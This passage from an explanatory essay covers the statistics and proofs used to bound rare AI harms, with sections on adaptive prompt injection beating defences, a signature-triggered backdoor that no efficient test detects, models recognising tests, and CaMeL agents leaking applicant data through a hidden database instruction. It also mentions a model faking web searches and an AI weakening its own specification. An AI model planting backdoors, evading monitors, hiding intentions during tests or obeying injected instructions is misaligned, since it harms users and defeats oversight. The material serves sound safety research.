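The factor of 0.77 assumes 520 independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. The factor then weakens from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

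In adaptive testing, an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

The prompts must also resemble the use the claim is about. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks against 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

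### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation researchers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

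Butler and Finelli reject two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs engineers have already fixed. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers might also write several versions of a program and take a vote of their outputs. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But suppose a misunderstanding shared by both teams makes the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. The pair then fails a thousand times as often, and a single test rig would need to run for more than a thousand years to reveal the problem. Testing therefore can't show that the versions are independent enough to justify the 10-billion-hour figure.

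People can make the same mistake with layered AI defences. If a filter misses 1% of attacks, the model behind it complies with 1%, and the two fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But attackers look for prompts that defeat both, so the failures may not be independent.

Fast testing helps only when inputs arrive slowly in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, could meet the aviation standard after 16 days of testing. A popular chatbot, by contrast, receives billions of queries a day.

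### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much a defence's apparent success can depend on who attacks it. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, gave the attacks large computing budgets, and held a competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after any untrusted text. Fixed prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed injections to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the best filter tested. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

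Even these stronger attacks do not establish an upper limit on the harm. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. If Nasr and colleagues had used only automated search, they too would have underestimated the harm.

### Forecasts of rare harm

Researchers can also use small tests to estimate harm that is too rare to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests a curve in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold.

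Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works with probability 10^-6, and the most effective of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 10^-2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, and 10^-1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

One test of this used requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In the broader results for the same quantity, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind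 of error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The test prompts came from the same source as the later prompts, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. If a model complies only after a secret password, its ten highest probabilities may not reflect this, so the forecast can be far too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harm for a single prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. It weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the original with probability 1 in a million, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples,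 the method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but the result of a single test can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give.

They also sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of the 10,000 was harmful for 74%. Such a test needs an extremely accurate judge, because one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Only 18% of the requests had at least one answer judged harmful for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge must wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 of that model's harmless answers.

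Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next answer, and compare the results with real traffic after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while acting as if the model had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

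For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages. They send random prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but its prompts come from an artificial distribution. The researchers warn that their figures for overlong and repetitive answers don't estimate how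 often such answers occur in real use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses patterns in a model's mistakes to estimate benchmark error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to agents other than language models, and trains them to make their worst cases easier to forecast. None of these methods proves an upper bound, because the true rate can be higher than the estimate.

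### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains a model for someone else can give it a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the public key can check:

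1. The trainer adds a component that treats a few unimportant digits of each input as a signature for the rest.
2. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the model answers normally.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the trainer wants.

This method works for any model. In one that screens loan applications, for example, the signature could be encoded in the last digits of the requested amount. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything, but one who can read the model's parameters might spot the component that checks signatures.

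Another construction keeps a backdoor hidden even from someone with full access to the parameters and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than one covering only tests that use inputs alone, because someone with full access can also run all of those tests. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but chooses the network's initial "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

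The theorem also limits robustness verifiers. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify honestly trained networks of this kind. It would never certify the backdoored ones, because a small change to any input can flip their answer. Anyone could then use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks either.

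The proof for full access covers only networks with a single layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Other researchers have extended the result to language models with a cryptographic tool that makes programs unreadable, but the tool is far too slow for practical use.

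*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that strongly compresses the input. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. The paper also reports that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides.

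An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. It proves that if the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Tests on four language models agreed with this. The attack and its reconstruction both worked when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The theorem doesn't help a defender who has never seen a trigger, and it doesn't show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

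### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask the model about random inputs and combine its answers. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round at some large value, like hours on a clock, and the right answers follow a rule with

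f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. The attacker has corrupted 1% of the model's answers, including the one for x. The user picks r at random, asks for the answers at x + r and r, and subtracts. Each of these inputs is random by itself, so the chance that either answer is corrupt is at most 2%. Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely. The attacker could defeat the method only by corrupting many more answers, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

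This gives an upper bound on the harm from a backdoor that no test can detect. But the proofs cover only tasks whose right answers are close to simple mathematical forms, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a form for deciding whether a request is harmful. Adding random noise to the input, as in randomized smoothing, isn't a substitute, because an attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs.

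### Tests that a model can recognise

A model with deceptive aims could behave well whenever it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and say whether each came from a test or from real use. They classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases during such tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

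These results show that the model can recognise tests, but not that it has deceptive aims. Still, they make a clean result hard to interpret. If a deceptive model and an honest one both pass, the test can't distinguish them. Running more tests may not help, because the same decision to behave well could produce every result. Kaur adds that a control model that doesn't hold back would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

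Simulated deployments reduce this problem, since the model's awareness of being tested stayed within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use. But they can reveal only deception that occurs in the sampled conversations and that a grader recognises. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on the model's written reasoning, where future models may hide their intentions or leave out important steps.

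### How developers word their claims

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to interpret a test that found no failures. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures described how strongly the trials depended on one another.

In the model card for Claude 2, the rate of harmful output can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

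The table shows what a developer would need in order to justify different wordings.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We saw no harmful answers to 520 prompts" | The test record and an accurate judge |
| "The harm rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence" | The same, plus independent prompts from a stated collection |
| "Attacks that worked on nine of ten control models failed on this one" | A description of the controls and the attacks |
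| "Nobody can get this model to do the task" | A proof that covers every method of elicitation |

For very rare harms, a larger benchmark may not justify a stronger claim. Suppose a developer is comparing two possible rates of harm, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean answers can't halve its odds relative to the lower rate. In such cases, Kaur recommends that developers state that clean tests can't certify the model for this harm, and name the other evidence they rely on.

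## Proofs about whole networks and whole systems

Most of the proofs so far cover small changes to one input or the possible answers to one prompt. Some researchers instead try to prove how a network behaves across all its inputs, or what an AI agent can do with its tools. A more ambitious proposal would bound the probability that an AI system causes harm in the outside world.

### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

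The simplest way to prove how often a network makes mistakes is to run it on every possible input, which is feasible only for toy tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) look for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

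The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Because attention averages the contributions of the numbers in a list, a proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. For example, the network is right on the list 50, 12, 7, 30 if it is right on every list that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one other number from the original list, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 or 50, 7, 7, 30.

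Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the full check, the three-number check and 100 shorter ones. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
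| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Lists with at most three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| A shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without one correction | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| A cruder approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

The correction in the third row fixes the mistake the analyst made with the heater. The proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z takes too long. Finding the lowest value of each term separately is fast, but it lets y take a different value in each term. Gross and colleagues move the part of g that depends mainly on y into the first term, so using a different y in the second term loosens the bound less.

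For this task, random testing gives a tighter limit on the error rate than any of the shorter proofs. A tester who tried 1,000 random lists and found one error could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.5%. The proofs have no such statistical uncertainty. In principle, they could also prove limits far too low to confirm by testing, although none of the shorter ones comes close to doing so.

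The proofs also measure how good an explanation is. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when a network's attention more closely matched the researchers' simplified description of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for explanations obtained by other methods.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to longer calculations is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In one attempt, they approximated several of the network's weight matrices separately. Each approximation was close, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the most harmful way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

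Suppose a network's correct answer leads by 0.5 points, and 100 poorly understood parts can each shift this lead by 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case, the shifts add up to 1 point and reverse the answer, so the proof fails. But if the shifts were independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of losing the lead would be less than one in a million.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded this work, studies estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described this idea in 2022, and Gross and colleagues suggest that such estimates might replace worst-case proofs where errors accumulate. Such an estimate isn't an upper bound, because the true failure rate can be far higher than estimated if the 100 shifts have a common cause that nobody has noticed, such as a hidden backdoor.

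According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers found useful compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations. They wrote these proofs by hand, which is the main difficulty in extending the approach to larger models. The paper proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activity using features shared across that network's layers.

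### Keeping instructions apart from data

A developer can sometimes prove what an agent will not do without proving anything about the language model inside it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, does this for prompt injections. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

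1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. A *quarantined* model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, records that the address came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address isn't one the user trusts, it can ask the user for approval.

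Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the email, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. This property is called *control-flow integrity*. If the harm is defined as untrusted text making the agent take a step outside its program, the upper bound on its probability is zero for every possible email, provided that the interpreter works correctly.

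The email can still trick the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Only the policy in the last step prevents that, and someone has to write and maintain such policies. Willison also worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything.

### What the tests of CaMeL found

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and hides attacks in the data they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completes about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks and found a much larger drop in completed tasks when its policies were on. The table compares CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, using GPT-5.2.

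| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The table leaves out the many CaMeL runs under attack that didn't finish. The attack runs repeat the same 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would normally never call, so separating instructions from data is usually enough to stop it. The policies matter mainly in the other 47. With no successes in 47 combinations, the attack success rate could be as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

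The separation itself also failed on one task when the policies were off. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose any action without making the program depart from its plan.

Garby and colleagues also found ways to make CaMeL's interpreter fail to track secrets. Suppose a program starts with two flags, A and B, both set to "true". If the user's bank balance is above some limit, the program sets A to "false". If A is still "true", the program then sets B to "false". B is now "true" only if the balance is above the limit. But when the balance is high, the program skips the step that changes B, so the interpreter never marks B as secret. The program can then reveal the secret by sending an email only if B is "true". An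 attacker can't write this program directly, but CaMeL has no theorem guaranteeing that the programs its model writes are free of such leaks.

Randori runs on an interpreter with such a theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The privileged model may write *endorsements*, which mark particular untrusted data as trusted. In programs without endorsements, changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any trusted outcome, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This resembles differential privacy with ε = 0.

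Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The program had endorsed the file, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. Without endorsements, Randori blocks this attack but can't do the user's task either. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsements lowered the share of completed tasks from 75% to 62.5%.

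### When safe parts make an unsafe system

A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents with the policies turned off. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the attacker hid an instruction in the database.

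The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their original programs. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

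The researchers address this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing data from a tool. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with the separate channels.

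The tests alone couldn't have shown the value of the new design. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so its record on this benchmark is the same with and without the design. For each model, a clean record is still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The design argument covers untried attacks, but only those that work by adding steps to an agent's program.

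The protection again made the agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points from ordinary CaMeL and another 0.85 from the separate channels.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the privileged model must write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the privileged model write branches in advance for many situations, such as a login page or a cookie notice. On the benchmark OSWorld, this retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can still put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent may click it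 and land on a malicious website. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because the click was already in the program. A policy can't easily prevent it either, because a click has no fixed meaning, unlike a command to send money.

### A bound on harm in the world

The proposal for *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, extends this approach to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts:

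- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. For example, it may require that an action adds at most one in a million to the probability of a blackout.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Critics' main argument against the proposal is that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near future. They give five reasons. Proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the physical world. The most serious threats involve people and societies, which are too complex to model precisely. Even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world that nobody can collect. AI will help with proofs long before it helps with modelling. Finally, nobody can easily check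 that a real machine is the one the proof describes.

The first premise is true of all engineering. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance rover's landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely on Mars, because that also depended on the hardware and the atmosphere.

Martinez Suñé, who now works on a British programme based on the proposal, says it requires only a quantified limit on the probability of failure, in reply to critics who sometimes say it promises a failure rate of zero. The verifier may be a procedure that calculates this probability and converges to the right answer at a known rate, so it doesn't have to produce a formal proof.

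This reply corrects the description of the goal, but the limit still depends on the world model. The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm if the model is right, plus the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. If the proof limits the first to one in a million and experts estimate the second at 1%, the total could be slightly above 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change this, and the 1% is an unproven judgement.

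The second and third premises matter more for some specifications than for others. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful, researchers would have to predict how any new virus affects a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no such simulation, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

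The proposal's supporters also recognise that the fifth premise is a practical problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question and not another.

### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

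The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned call for projects in physical industries. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

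According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total and focuses first on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software security is a more modest goal than bounding AI's effects on the world, but it suits proofs much better because a program is a mathematical object and its specification can be precise. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Those tests checked the assumptions as well as the proofs, because the attackers could try anything the real system allowed.

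### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of research-level mathematics that computers then checked step by step. With this check, readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple notes that it also makes it harder for an AI to cheat during training. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

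Using AI to write proofs addresses one obstacle described above, that people had to write compact proofs by hand. It could also make it practical to verify interpreters such as CaMeL's. But AI can't find a short proof if every valid proof has to go through every input, and it can't prove a limit that is false.

A proof checker also does not check whether the theorem is about the right thing. It would accept the proof about the heater even if real attackers could change the readings by more than 1 unit. An AI that writes both the program and its specification can make the proof easy by weakening the specification. For example, if the specification says only "never send data to a stranger", a program that does nothing satisfies it.

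Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the ARIA programme therefore develops ways for people to examine both, such as having AI look for unusual cases that a specification permits but its author would reject.
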